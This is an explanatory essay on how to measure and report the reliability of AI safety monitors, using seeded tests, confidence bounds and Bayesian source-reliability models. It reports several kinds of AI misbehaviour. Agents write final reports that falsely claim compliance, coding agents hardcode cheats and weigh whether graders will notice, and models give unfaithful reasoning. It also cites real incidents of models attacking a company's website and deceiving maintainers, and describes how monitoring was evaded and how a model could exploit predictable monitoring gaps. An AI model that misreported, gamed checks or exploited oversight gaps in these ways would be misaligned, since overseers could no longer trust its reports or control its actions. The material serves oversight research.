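Exame describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and didn't mention that they had used the hints.

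A monitor could do the same. Suppose it flags a customer because the company's name resembles that of a known attacker, but its report cites "unusual file access". An investigator might confirm that the file access was unusual and uphold the flag without learning that the name was the actual reason for it.

The low percentages probably exaggerate the problem. Exame also cites work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the steps in a model's reasoning without being mentioned. By other measures, more than half of some models' supposedly unfaithful explanations counted as faithful. The hint experiments used exam-style questions and models from early 2025, so they show that a stated reason can be false but don't measure how often a current monitor's reasons are false.

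Summaries can also introduce errors, because the reader may never see the original. During AISI's own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos tried to deceive the maintainers of a real software project. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the model summarising Mythos's reasoning apparently refused to continue at one point, writing that it couldn't help with such plans. The summary therefore left out the reasoning just when an investigator would most have wanted it. Readers can easily notice a refusal, but they would have no warning if a fluent summary left out the same passage.

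Models can also add false details. Anthropic's September analysis used a tool that writes a paragraph describing a model's internal activity, and Anthropic warns that the tool can produce plausible but false statements. The researchers gave its output significant weight only when a second tool supported it. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, gave delivery times, and reported progress on work it couldn't do. Neither source measures how often a monitor's summary contains invented details. Until someone does, a detail that appears only in a summary needs to be checked against the transcript before it is treated as a finding.

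### Models that report on themselves

An AI model could also report on itself. It has already seen the whole task, so nobody needs to pay for a second model to read the transcript. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts at this, including OpenAI's work on "confessions", which trains models to admit violations after they finish a task. Other researchers have trained agents to report their own scheming by calling a special tool.

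The paper raises two doubts about this approach. A confession depends on the model's ability to report its internal states, which is still unreliable, and a model that knows how to use a reporting tool may not use it when it has misbehaved.

Later studies of the ordinary reports agents write when they finish a job suggest that the second doubt is serious. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) placed agents in realistic work environments and examined the final reports they wrote after breaking a rule. The totals below cover 99 reports from five of the six models that broke rules most often.

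| What the final report contained | Reports |
|---|---|
| A false statement that the agent had complied | 44 |
| The action, without calling it a violation | 35 |
| The violation, with a justification | 12 |
| The violation, plainly disclosed | 6 |
| No mention of the violation | 2 |

The 35 reports in the second row are more useful than they seem because each contains the observation, and a reader who knows the rules can draw the missing inference. The 44 false statements are much worse because they give the reader a reason to stop looking.

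Only 18 of the 99 reports disclosed a violation. If agents that follow the rules never confess to breaking them, the absence of a confession has a likelihood ratio of 81/99, or about 0.8, so it should barely lower a recipient's estimate of the odds that something went wrong. A missing confession is stronger evidence of compliance from six other models, which broke rules at lower rates and disclosed the violation in most of their runs, although the samples were smaller (ten runs for Qwen 3.8 27B and five for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash).

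Partial disclosure can be hard to recognise. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied coding agents that cheated by writing special cases into their programs. In 34% of the cheating episodes, the agent described its approach in its reasoning as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. In 35%, it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

Two judges, AI or human, might not notice the same words in an agent's report. The study counted 259 reports that disclosed the conflict at least partly, but many used neutral terms such as "compatibility value". This term identifies the special case but doesn't indicate that it violates the specification. A manager who searched the reports for the word "cheat" would miss the violation, and a monitor that read only the reports might miss it too.

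A model's answers about its own actions also depend on how the question is framed. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. Its answers acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time with the ordinary question, and 27% of the time when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

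Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company's website in another of the incidents, gave even less stable answers. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model answered every time that the authorisation did not cover this. An investigator who stopped after the first question would usually have recorded the attack as authorised.

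## How can a monitor's track record be measured and stated?

Published error rates apply to the monitors researchers tested, so a company that wants a track record for its own monitor has to collect the evidence itself. It can check a sample of the flags, plant known incidents (seeded tests), or read a random sample of the records the monitor didn't flag. The table applies all three methods to an invented monitor.

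| What the company does | Result | What this supports, at 95% confidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks 50 flags chosen at random | Reviewers confirm 45 | Precision is between about 78% and 97% | How many incidents the monitor missed |
| Plants 30 known incidents | The monitor catches all 30 | It misses at most about 10% of incidents like these | Its recall on other kinds of incident |
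| Reads 3,000 transcripts, chosen at random from 10 million unflagged ones | Reviewers find no incidents | At most about 10,000 of the 10 million contain incidents | Whether the true number is near 10,000 or near zero |

### Checking the flags

If reviewers confirm 45 of 50 flags, the best single estimate of precision is 90%, and the exact 95% confidence interval is about 78% to 97%. This interval covers the true values that would make the result unsurprising. If the true precision were 78%, a sample of 50 flags would contain 45 or more real incidents only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 97%, the sample would contain 45 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. If reviewers confirmed 450 of 500 flags, the interval would shrink to about 87% to 92%.

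The interval accounts only for sampling error. Reviewers who are short of time will start with the most alarming flags, which are more likely to be real, so the measured precision will be too high. The company also has to leave planted cases out of the count. Many of the roughly 1,000 conversations from OpenAI's internal monitor came from red-teaming, and counting those as confirmed incidents would overstate the monitor's precision in ordinary work. Reviewers can't always settle a flag, so "45 confirmed, 2 rejected, 3 undecided" is better than "90%". They also sometimes dismiss real incidents by mistake, which makes the monitor look less precise than it is.

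### Planting known incidents

Airports have used seeded tests for at least two decades. Bombs and guns turn up so rarely in luggage that an X-ray officer's ordinary work gives almost no evidence of whether the officer would notice one. Threat image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag. The airport knows how many images it inserted, so it can calculate recall. Many countries require threat image projection, and airports also use it to identify officers who miss too many threats, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022).

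Some of the inserted images look unrealistic, because of visual artefacts or because nobody would pack a threat that way. An officer who learned to recognise the artefacts could score well and still miss a real bomb. An AI company has the same problem if a language model writes all its seeded transcripts in a recognisable style.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also sends covert testers through checkpoints with prohibited items, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. An inserted image tests only whether the officer recognises a threat on the screen, whereas a covert test also checks the machine and the search that should follow. For an AI monitor, the equivalent would be to have an agent misbehave harmlessly in the live system and see whether anyone responds.

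The airport records also had gaps. In 2005 GAO found that TSA ran the threat image software only on passenger screening machines, so it produced no results for checked baggage. Some airports failed to report their results, and GAO's *Aviation Security* tracked the percentage that didn't from 2009 to 2014.

A seeded test gives recall only for the kind of incident planted. In April, Anthropic published results for the internal monitor that reads only what an agent wrote. The monitor flagged all three conversations with models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and 96% of a set of conversations selected for stealthy sabotage. It flagged 72% of a set of invented passages of reasoning about high-stakes actions. In some of the passages it missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. It is debatable whether these are incidents, though Anthropic would have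 liked to catch the clearer ones. A single average over the three sets would depend mostly on how many cases of each kind Anthropic had included.

Recall is even harder to measure for incidents designed to evade the monitor. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring, and the best strategy almost always got past the monitor that reads prompts and replies. Anthropic still thinks this monitor's recall is probably high, because a model would have to know about such a strategy to use it. That may be right for today's models, but the seeded results can't establish it.

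### The rule of three

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a monitor rarely misses incidents. If a monitor misses a share *m* of incidents, the chance that it catches all *n* seeded cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. With 30 cases, a monitor that misses 10% of incidents would still get a perfect score about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). To support a claim that the monitor misses less than 1%, a company would need about 300 cases without a miss.

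The rule assumes that the cases are independent. Thirty versions of the same phishing email, with different names and addresses, are closer to one test than to thirty.

The same rule applies to unflagged transcripts. If 3,000 randomly chosen ones are all clean, the share with incidents could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is 10,000 in 10 million. This is a very loose bound for rare events. The invented monitor in the first section caught 90 incidents and missed 10, and a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 0.3% chance of including any of those 10. Someone who had only the clean sample and the 90 confirmed incidents could conclude only that recall was between 0.9% and 100%.

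Reviewers can learn more by sampling transcripts where misses are likely. Suppose 50,000 of 10 million unflagged transcripts scored just below the threshold. If reviewers check a random 3,000 of those 50,000 and find no incidents, the group probably contains at most about 50. This result doesn't apply to the other 9.95 million transcripts, which would include any incident the monitor scored as clearly harmless.

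Anthropic's April update describes some checks of this sort, in which its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated tests of behaviour. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches and other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. Anthropic reports that they did not see "many important false negatives". Without knowing how many transcripts they read and how many false negatives they found, readers can't calculate an upper bound on the false negative rate.

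### Twenty-one evaluators in a school product

MagicSchool makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, and uses language models as evaluators to check the tools' answers. Each evaluator looks for one kind of failure, such as a false statement or a badly handled crisis, and its flags go to analysts who decide whether the product needs to change. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how false alarms came to dominate these flags. Over six months the evaluators made 2.5 million judgments and reported 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined these reports and did not corroborate 94% of them.

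The team then recalibrated 21 evaluators by choosing the best model for each and rewriting many of the instructions so that only clear, material failures counted. Most evaluators now judge each answer up to three, four or five times and flag it only if every run finds a failure.

On a benchmark of 2,482 invented cases, the number flagged fell from 2,086 to 72. Several evaluators can flag the same case, so the team also counted individual flags.

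| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 2,086 | 72 |
| Individual flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The new evaluators found more real failures with about one-fiftieth of the flags. The comparison is a little uneven, because people checked all 88 later flags by hand but used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier flags. The team also tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, so precision may be lower on new cases. The totals leave out another five evaluators that never reached an acceptable rate of flags.

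Rohlfs and colleagues warn against treating an alert rate (the share of all cases that an evaluator flags) as a false-positive rate. The three evaluators with the highest alert rates after the changes differed in accuracy, though they look about equally good by alert rate alone. The one that checks for incomplete answers flagged 0.81% of cases, and all 20 of its flags were false alarms. The evaluators for malformed and truncated answers flagged 0.64% and 0.56%, and all 30 of their flags were real failures.

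A low alert rate doesn't show that a monitor works either, because a monitor that is switched off never raises an alert. The team therefore also wrote 570 examples of severe failures, 12 to 79 for each evaluator, and the recalibrated evaluators caught all of them.

For the evaluator with 12 severe cases, the perfect score shows only that it catches at least 73.5% of such failures. For student safety, which had 79 cases, the lower bound is 95.4%. These bounds are lower than the rule of three would give because they allow a 2.5% chance of a perfect score by luck, not 5%. Rohlfs and colleagues don't call the results recall, because the severe cases were deliberately unambiguous. Requiring every run to agree may well miss borderline failures, and the researchers say the rule would be wrong for a system that moderates conversations live.

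### Choosing the false-alarm rate first

An operator can also decide how many false alarms are acceptable and then calculate the alarm threshold from data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple version. As a model writes its output, a verifier, usually a second model, scores the output for safety. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below the threshold.

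A false alarm here means any alarm during a safe output. Counting whole outputs matters because small risks at each step add up. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of safe 100-step outputs would trigger at least one.

To set the threshold, the operator needs a calibration set of outputs that someone has already labelled safe or unsafe. Let *n* be the number of safe ones and ε the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The operator picks the highest threshold that satisfies:

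(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × (share of the *n* safe outputs flagged) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

With 999 safe outputs and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them, since (9 + 1)/1,000 = 1%. The extra 1/(*n* + 1) allows for the calibration set being only a sample.

This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator could have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 1%. A stricter version keeps the rate below 1% for, say, 95% of possible sets. Under an exact binomial bound, this would allow four flags among the 999 instead of nine. The bound that Schirmer and colleagues use is slightly more cautious than the exact binomial one.

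Guaranteeing a low limit takes a lot of data. The invented monitor in the first section would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 110,000 for half its flags to be real. According to the formula, the operator would need at least about 110,000 labelled harmless transcripts to guarantee that rate. The limits in one of the paper's experiments ranged from 5% to 50%, far above the rates needed when incidents are rare.

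A monitor can meet a guaranteed false-alarm limit and still have very poor recall. In the experiments, the thresholds kept false alarms within their limits, but the share of unsafe outputs caught depended heavily on the verifier. On one set of harmful outputs, a verifier trained for the task caught nearly everything. On conversations from a red-teaming exercise, a general-purpose verifier caught less than 80%. In a test on mathematical errors with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, a dedicated verifier caught over 90%, while a monitor that used the writing model's word probabilities caught around half.

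The same method can limit misses instead, but the operator then needs labelled incidents, and most companies have few. Both versions require the calibration set to come from the same distribution as live traffic. If customers start using agents for a new kind of work, or attackers change their methods, the guarantee no longer applies, and the monitor gives no sign of this.

### One record for each configuration

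A new underlying model can abruptly change a monitor's record. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind the evaluator for factual accuracy, and the share of answers that passed fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The product had not changed, but staff had to spend time establishing that the drop came from the evaluator.

Smaller changes are harder to interpret, especially when some results improve and others get worse. For the monitor that reads prompts and replies, Anthropic switched to a version that reasons in writing before it decides. The new version flagged 100% of invented transcripts of dangerous behaviour, up from 92%, but five of seven real internal transcripts that showed reckless behaviour or a security risk, down from six. Five out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 96%, so the second result is not evidence that either version is better at real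 incidents.

The length of a transcript can affect a monitor's measured recall. When Anthropic put a long stretch of harmless text before its test incidents, the older version flagged 81% of them, and the figure fell to 77% when that text was twice as long. The newer version flagged 87% at both lengths. A company that tests its monitor only on short transcripts may overestimate its recall on an agent's day-long run.

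Precision also changes with how common incidents are in the transcripts, even if the monitor stays the same. The invented monitor's precision would rise from 0.9% to about 90% in a red-teaming exercise where one transcript in 100 contains an incident. The 90% figure would badly mislead someone deciding whether to act on a flag from ordinary traffic.

A usable statement of a monitor's track record has to specify what the company tested and where. For example, a company could write, "Monitor version 4.2, with the instructions of 1 October and a threshold of 7, read 25% of internal coding runs in October and November. Reviewers checked a random 50 of its 212 flags and confirmed 45. The monitor caught all 30 seeded cases of password theft. We have not tested it on sabotage." The recipient can work out confidence intervals from the raw counts, and can see from the last sentence that the result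 for password theft should not be applied to a different kind of incident.

When the company installs version 4.3, it can rerun the seeded cases overnight, but it needs new flags before it can estimate precision again. Until then, the more similar the two versions are, the more the company can rely on the old version's record.

### When no flags means no monitoring

The most serious gap in a monitor's record can come from traffic it never read. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The first models with this protection came out in May 2025, but Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, lacked it until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges on these platforms. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many had no screening that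 could stop even a less capable attacker.

A software setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging, so no alerts reached reviewers and nothing showed that alerts were missing. In February, with the gap still open, Anthropic published a risk report that did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. The report rated the risk from Anthropic's models as very low, and Anthropic has since revised that rating to low.

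How much the absence of a flag means depends on coverage:

likelihood ratio of no flag = (1 − coverage × recall) / (1 − coverage × false-positive rate)

The evidence from a monitor's silence can be stated as a ratio, the probability of no flag if an incident occurred divided by the probability of no flag if none did. If a monitor with 90% recall and a low false-positive rate reads everything, this ratio is about 0.1, so silence cuts the odds of an incident to about a tenth of what they were. If it reads a random quarter of the traffic, the ratio is about 0.78. If it reads nothing, the ratio is exactly 1, however good the classifier is, so 133 million exchanges without an alert provided no evidence of safety.

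Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

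Staff read all 62, so sampling error doesn't affect that result. The 30 are a sample, so by the same reasoning as the rule of three, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been concerning. Neither check can detect what Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

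The formula assumes that the unread traffic is a random sample, but a model or person who knows where the monitor isn't looking can choose to act there. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that a model could in principle predict some of the gaps in its internal monitoring. It argued that these gaps were probably closer to a fixed loss of recall than to a weakness Claude would exploit, because its models did not mention them when asked to guess the monitoring's main weaknesses. This is some evidence, but a model that intended to use a gap would have a reason not to mention it. thezvi objects to leaving any predictable gap, such as steps in which an agent calls no tools, and proposes giving every output a small chance of being read.

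Seeded tests can find gaps like the one on the feedback platforms if staff plant them in live traffic. If someone had sent an obviously dangerous request through a contractor's account in May 2025, it would have gone through unblocked and revealed the fault that day. Tests of the classifier alone would have passed for all eleven months because the classifier was working.

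## How much should a report count when its source has little or no record?

A company that installs a new monitor has to respond to its first flags before reviewers have checked enough of them to measure its precision. Three or four checked flags provide some evidence, and so does the previous monitor's record. The company can combine them into an estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on the company's initial assumptions.

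### Three correct reports out of three

Suppose reviewers check a monitor's first three flags and confirm all of them. Its measured precision is 100%, but few people would bet on the next hundred flags all being real. A common remedy is to add some imaginary earlier cases to the count. These represent the prior, meaning what the company believed about the monitor before it saw any results. For yes-or-no outcomes, statisticians use a beta prior. If the prior is worth *a* correct flags and *b* false ones:

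estimated precision = (*a* + flags confirmed) / (*a* + *b* + flags checked)

The uniform prior treats every precision from 0% to 100% as equally plausible before any flags are checked. This is equivalent to starting the record with one imaginary confirmed flag and one imaginary false one. If a source's first three flags are all confirmed, its estimated precision is (1 + 3) / (2 + 3), or 80%. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) used this prior to rate traders in online markets.

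Suppose the company has already checked 20 flags from similar new monitors and confirmed six. If it uses those as the prior, the same three successes give (6 + 3) / (20 + 3), or 39%. Both estimates are rough, with a 95% range of about 40% to 99% for the uniform prior and about 20% to 60% for the prior from similar monitors.

| Flags confirmed | Estimate from the uniform prior | Estimate from 20 earlier cases, 6 correct |
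|---|---|---|
| None checked | 50% | 30% |
| 3 of 3 | 80% | 39% |
| 45 of 50 | 88% | 73% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 88% |

When only three of a source's reports have been checked, its estimated reliability depends mostly on the prior, which hardly matters after 500 checks. An early estimate of "80% reliable" is therefore of little use to a recipient who doesn't also know the prior.

### Which monitors belong in the comparison?

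Using the uniform prior means expecting half of a new monitor's flags to be real. Although this prior looks neutral, it is very generous when incidents are rare. The hypothetical monitor in the first section had excellent error rates, but only 0.9% of its flags were real.

Records from comparable monitors make a better prior, but the estimate depends heavily on which monitors count as comparable. MagicSchool's evaluators had a precision of 0.6% before the team recalibrated them and 48.9% afterwards. If a company gives the prior the weight of 20 cases and three out of three flags are confirmed, the estimated precision is 14% using the lower figure and 56% using the higher one. The company could defend the higher figure if it had tuned its new monitor on similar traffic, but not if it had only just written the instructions.

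The right weight for the prior depends on how much the monitors in the group differ. Among MagicSchool's recalibrated evaluators, one raised 20 flags that were all false, while two others raised 30 that were all real. An average of 49% is far from the precision of any of these three. With a group this varied, the prior should perhaps be worth one case instead of 20, and three successes would then raise the estimate to 87%. If every monitor in the group had a precision close to 49%, three successes would mostly be luck, and the 56% estimate from a 20-case prior would be about right.

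A precision measured in a red-teaming exercise is also a poor prior for ordinary traffic, because the base rates differ. A company can avoid this problem by estimating recall and the false-positive rate separately. Suppose a monitor catches 30 of 30 seeded incidents and flags none of 1,000 harmless transcripts. With uniform priors, its estimated recall is 31/32 and its false-positive rate is 1/1,002, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of roughly 970. The company can apply that ratio to the base rate in live traffic. The ratio is still uncertain, because the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, which would reduce the ratio to about 320.

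With a generous prior, a source with a poor record can also raise its score by changing its name. Jøsang and Ismail point out that a dishonest trader can escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new name. Under the uniform prior, the estimated reliability of a monitor with three correct flags out of 30 would rise from 13% to 50% if its owner relabelled it as a new product. Basing the prior on the monitors that the company has replaced removes most of this advantage.

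They also describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built by rating each other and making some honest sales. Two monitors have a similarly unreliable record if their only "confirmed" flags are ones they confirmed for each other. A long run of correct reports about trivial matters also doesn't show that a monitor is right about serious ones.

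### Borrowing an earlier version's record

The closest comparison for a new monitor is usually its previous version. Suppose reviewers confirmed 45 of 50 flags from version 4.2, but only 3 of the first 10 from version 4.3. The company has to decide how much the old record should count when judging reports from the new version.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they want to use data from an earlier trial. One solution is the power prior, which multiplies the old successes and failures by a weight between 0 and 1. According to *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, the weight expresses how well the old and new data should agree. The estimates below add the weighted old results to a uniform prior and the ten new results.

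| Weight on the old record | Cases borrowed | Estimated precision of version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 33% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 correct of 5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 22.5 correct of 25 | 72% |
| 1 | 45 correct of 50 | 79% |

The result here depends almost entirely on the weight, and *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* calls the difficulty of choosing it the main criticism of the method. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* repeats the analysis with different weights to show whether the conclusion changes. In the example above it does, so the company should check more flags before it quotes any figure.

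The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, published in January 2026, includes borrowing from earlier trials among its examples. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, interprets the guidance to mean that drug companies should justify their priors, especially when they borrow outside data, and work out beforehand how the trial design will perform. An AI company could similarly fix the weight before it sees the new version's results. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose whichever weight makes the new version look best.

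Unlike a drug company, the AI company can also run both versions on the same old records. If version 4.3 still flags 44 of the 45 real incidents and raises only the same five false alarms, a high weight is easier to defend. But version 4.3 could raise new false alarms on transcripts that version 4.2 didn't flag, so the company needs to compare the two on those transcripts as well.

Another approach is to gradually reduce the weight of old results. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the counts of past successes and failures by a "forgetting factor" each time a new result arrives. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives the example of a source that succeeds five times and then fails once. The ordinary beta estimate of its chance of succeeding next time is 75%, but with a factor of 0.5 the estimate is just under 50%.

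Fading makes the estimate respond quickly to change, but it also limits how much a long record can count. With a factor of 0.9, the weights of past results are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10, so a monitor with 1,000 correct flags would get credit for about ten. (The paper states a limit of eight observations, but its formula gives ten.) ElSalamouny and colleagues found no accepted basis for choosing the factor. Gradual fading suits a source that changes at unknown times, such as a monitor whose vendor updates the model without notice. When the company knows the date of the change, a single discount on everything before that date makes more sense.

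### A witness who may be guessing

Beta estimates are of little use for a source with no checked reports. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, offer a simple model for that case, which they later used in their book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In the model, a source is either fully reliable or a randomiser whose reports are unrelated to the facts, and the recipient doesn't know which. Each report changes the recipient's beliefs about both the event and the source.

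Suppose a new monitor has a 50% chance of being reliable. If it isn't, it flags 10% of records at random. One record in 100 contains an incident. Now imagine 20,000 such cases, half with reliable monitors and half with randomisers:

- The reliable monitors flag the 100 real incidents among their 10,000 records, and nothing else.
- The randomisers flag 1,000 of their 10,000 records, and ten of those happen to contain real incidents.

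Of the 1,100 flags, 110 are real, so a flag raises the probability of an incident from 1% to 10%. Only 100 of the 1,100 came from reliable monitors, so the same flag lowers the probability that the monitor is reliable from 50% to 9%. The flag is good evidence of an incident (a likelihood ratio of 11), but incidents are rare enough that most flags come from randomisers.

Once the flag has lowered a recipient's trust in the monitor to 9%, it would be a mistake to judge the same flag again with that lower trust. Doing so would put the probability of an incident at 2% instead of 10%. NATO's separate grades for source and claim are meant to prevent this double discount.

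If an independent monitor of the same kind also flags the record, the odds of an incident rise by another factor of 11, from 11:99 to 121:99. The probability of an incident is now 55%, and the probability that the first monitor is reliable returns to 50%. Two independent reports from unproven sources can therefore justify a belief that neither report could justify alone.

| After the first flag | Probability of an incident | Probability that the first monitor is reliable |
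|---|---|---|
| No further evidence | 10% | 9% |
| An exact copy flags the record | 10% | 9% |
| The same monitor flags it again, and half of any random answers are repeats | 16% | 15% |
| The same monitor flags it again, with any random answer drawn afresh | about 50% | 50% |
| An independent monitor flags it | 55% | 50% |
| An independent monitor reads it and doesn't flag it | 5% | 5% |

An exact copy of a report adds nothing because it was bound to match the original. But Bovens and Hartmann prove that a repeated report from the same instrument always adds something if its random errors are new each time. A randomiser that flags 10% of records would flag a given record twice only 1% of the time, so a second flag makes it more likely that the monitor is reliable.

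A repeat report from the same monitor can be worth more than a report from an independent source. The independent report is better only if 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is less than 1, where *r* is the probability that a source is reliable and *a* is how often a randomiser reports an incident. In the example, that expression equals 0.9. If *r* were 30% instead of 50%, it would equal 1.26, and a repeat would raise the probability of an incident to 31%, compared with 22% for an independent report.

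That result depends on errors being independent from one run to the next, and a language model's errors are only partly independent. Running a monitor again on the same transcript can remove a mistake caused by random variation in its output, but not one caused by a misleading passage. If half of a randomiser's answers are repeats, as in the third row of the table, the second flag raises the probability only from 10% to 16%. Different models also share some errors, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement from a copy but weaker than agreement from an independent monitor.

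### Where the model is too simple

Seeded tests expose the model's biggest weakness. Suppose the new monitor catches three planted incidents. A randomiser would do that one time in 1,000, so the model raises the probability that the monitor is reliable from 50% to 99.9%, which implies that a recipient should be 99% sure of its next flag. That is far too confident, because three successes are compatible with a monitor that misses up to 63% of incidents, and they provide no evidence about false alarms. The model makes this error because it treats every source as either perfect or useless.

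The model also doesn't allow for a reliable monitor making an occasional mistake. If the monitor flags a transcript on one run and passes it on the next, the model treats it as certainly a randomiser, and the probability of an incident falls back to 1%. A real monitor may do this often when a transcript scores close to its threshold. With enough labelled cases, it is better to use measured error rates and keep the model for sources that have none.

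Claveau, a philosopher of science, objects both to treating unreliable sources as randomisers and to comparing only full independence with full dependence. His example is a test of whether neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The ICARUS team checked the OPERA team's surprising result with a separate detector, but the two teams were only partly independent because they used the same particle beam. Two AI monitors built on different models are similarly only partly independent if they read the same transcript.

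Still, the model is useful for understanding monitors that flag too much. Bovens and Hartmann show that when one instrument confirms two different signs of the same event, the second confirmation can lower the probability of the event. This happens when the instrument is probably unreliable, would give a positive result for almost anything, and is testing for weak signs. For example, an untested monitor might report that an agent compressed some files, and then that it opened a network connection. If the monitor reports such things about nearly every agent, the second report is mainly a reason to doubt the monitor.

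### Does a surprising claim count against its source?

In the model, one report of a rare incident reduces trust in the monitor from 50% to 9%. This seems unfair, because reporting rare incidents is a monitor's job. Philosophers have argued over a similar question since the eighteenth century, mostly in debates about miracles.

McGrew (2025) argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that an improbable claim doesn't always lower a witness's credibility. Suppose a witness says that ticket 482,913 won a fair lottery with a million tickets. That ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, but a witness who picked a number at random would have had the same chance of naming it. The two improbabilities cancel, so the report leaves the witness's credibility unchanged.

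An improbable report should lower trust in a monitor only when the kind of event it describes is rare, not when the report is merely specific. A report that an agent sent 2,113,406 bytes to a particular address at 03:14:07 is improbable because it is specific. A monitor that was guessing would be very unlikely to produce those details, and an engineer can check them in a log. A report that "the agent may be scheming" is improbable because scheming is rare, and a faulty monitor could easily produce it.

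McGrew shows that even when trust does fall, the report can still be strong evidence for its claim, and agreement from an independent witness can "give back" the lost credibility. In the example above, the probability of an incident rose tenfold while trust in the monitor fell, and the second monitor's flag restored that trust to 50%.

Several unrelated surprising claims damage a source's credibility more than one does. The philosopher Robert Fogelin used the example of Henry, who tells one story after another about meeting celebrities, to argue that improbability alone can make testimony unbelievable. McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, replies that Henry's testimony is hard to believe because he tells so many independent stories, much as it would look suspicious if one person won the lottery several times.

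The same happens if the untested monitor reads two unrelated records and flags both. The chance that it is reliable falls to 1%, and the probability that the first flag is real drops from 10% to 2%. Each unflagged record raises the odds of reliability by a factor of 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, so about 24 of them offset one flag. A company can therefore learn something from a new monitor's flag rate before anyone has checked any flags, though a low rate alone doesn't show that the monitor works.

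### How people reason about unfamiliar sources

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether people adjust their trust in a source according to how expected its claims are. In one experiment, 131 people rated a source's reliability from 0 to 10, read a claim by that source, and rated the source again. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the rating by about 0.45 points, and unexpected claims lowered it by about 1.12.

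A repeat study with 79 people found a similar rise in trust for expected claims. For unexpected claims, the estimated drop was only 0.2 points and the range included no change, so the evidence that surprise reduces trust is weaker than the first result suggests.

In a further experiment with 416 people, the effect carried over to a different topic. Participants read an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated how convincing they found a neutral claim from the same source, such as one about a new heart medicine. Those who had read the unexpected claim rated the neutral one about 0.64 points out of 10 lower, although nobody had told them the earlier claim was false. If recipients treat monitors the same way, an accurate but startling first report could make them take the next one less seriously, even if nobody checks the first.

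When a source seemed unreliable, such as a drug addict recommending valium, people also became less convinced of the claim than they had been before. Bovens and Hartmann's model doesn't allow this, because it treats an unreliable source as a randomiser, whose reports should leave belief unchanged. The result fits an alternative model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, in which a source can be worse than random, so that its reports are evidence for the opposite. A bad monitor's flags should rarely be treated this way, because they would be evidence of innocence only if they were more common on harmless records than on real incidents.

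Adjusting trust by how plausible a source sounds may not help much. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) simulated agents that received a series of reports from a source of unknown quality. Agents that kept revising their trust according to whether the reports matched their beliefs were hardly more accurate than agents that kept trust fixed at a moderate level. The alternative is to check flags against what actually happened.

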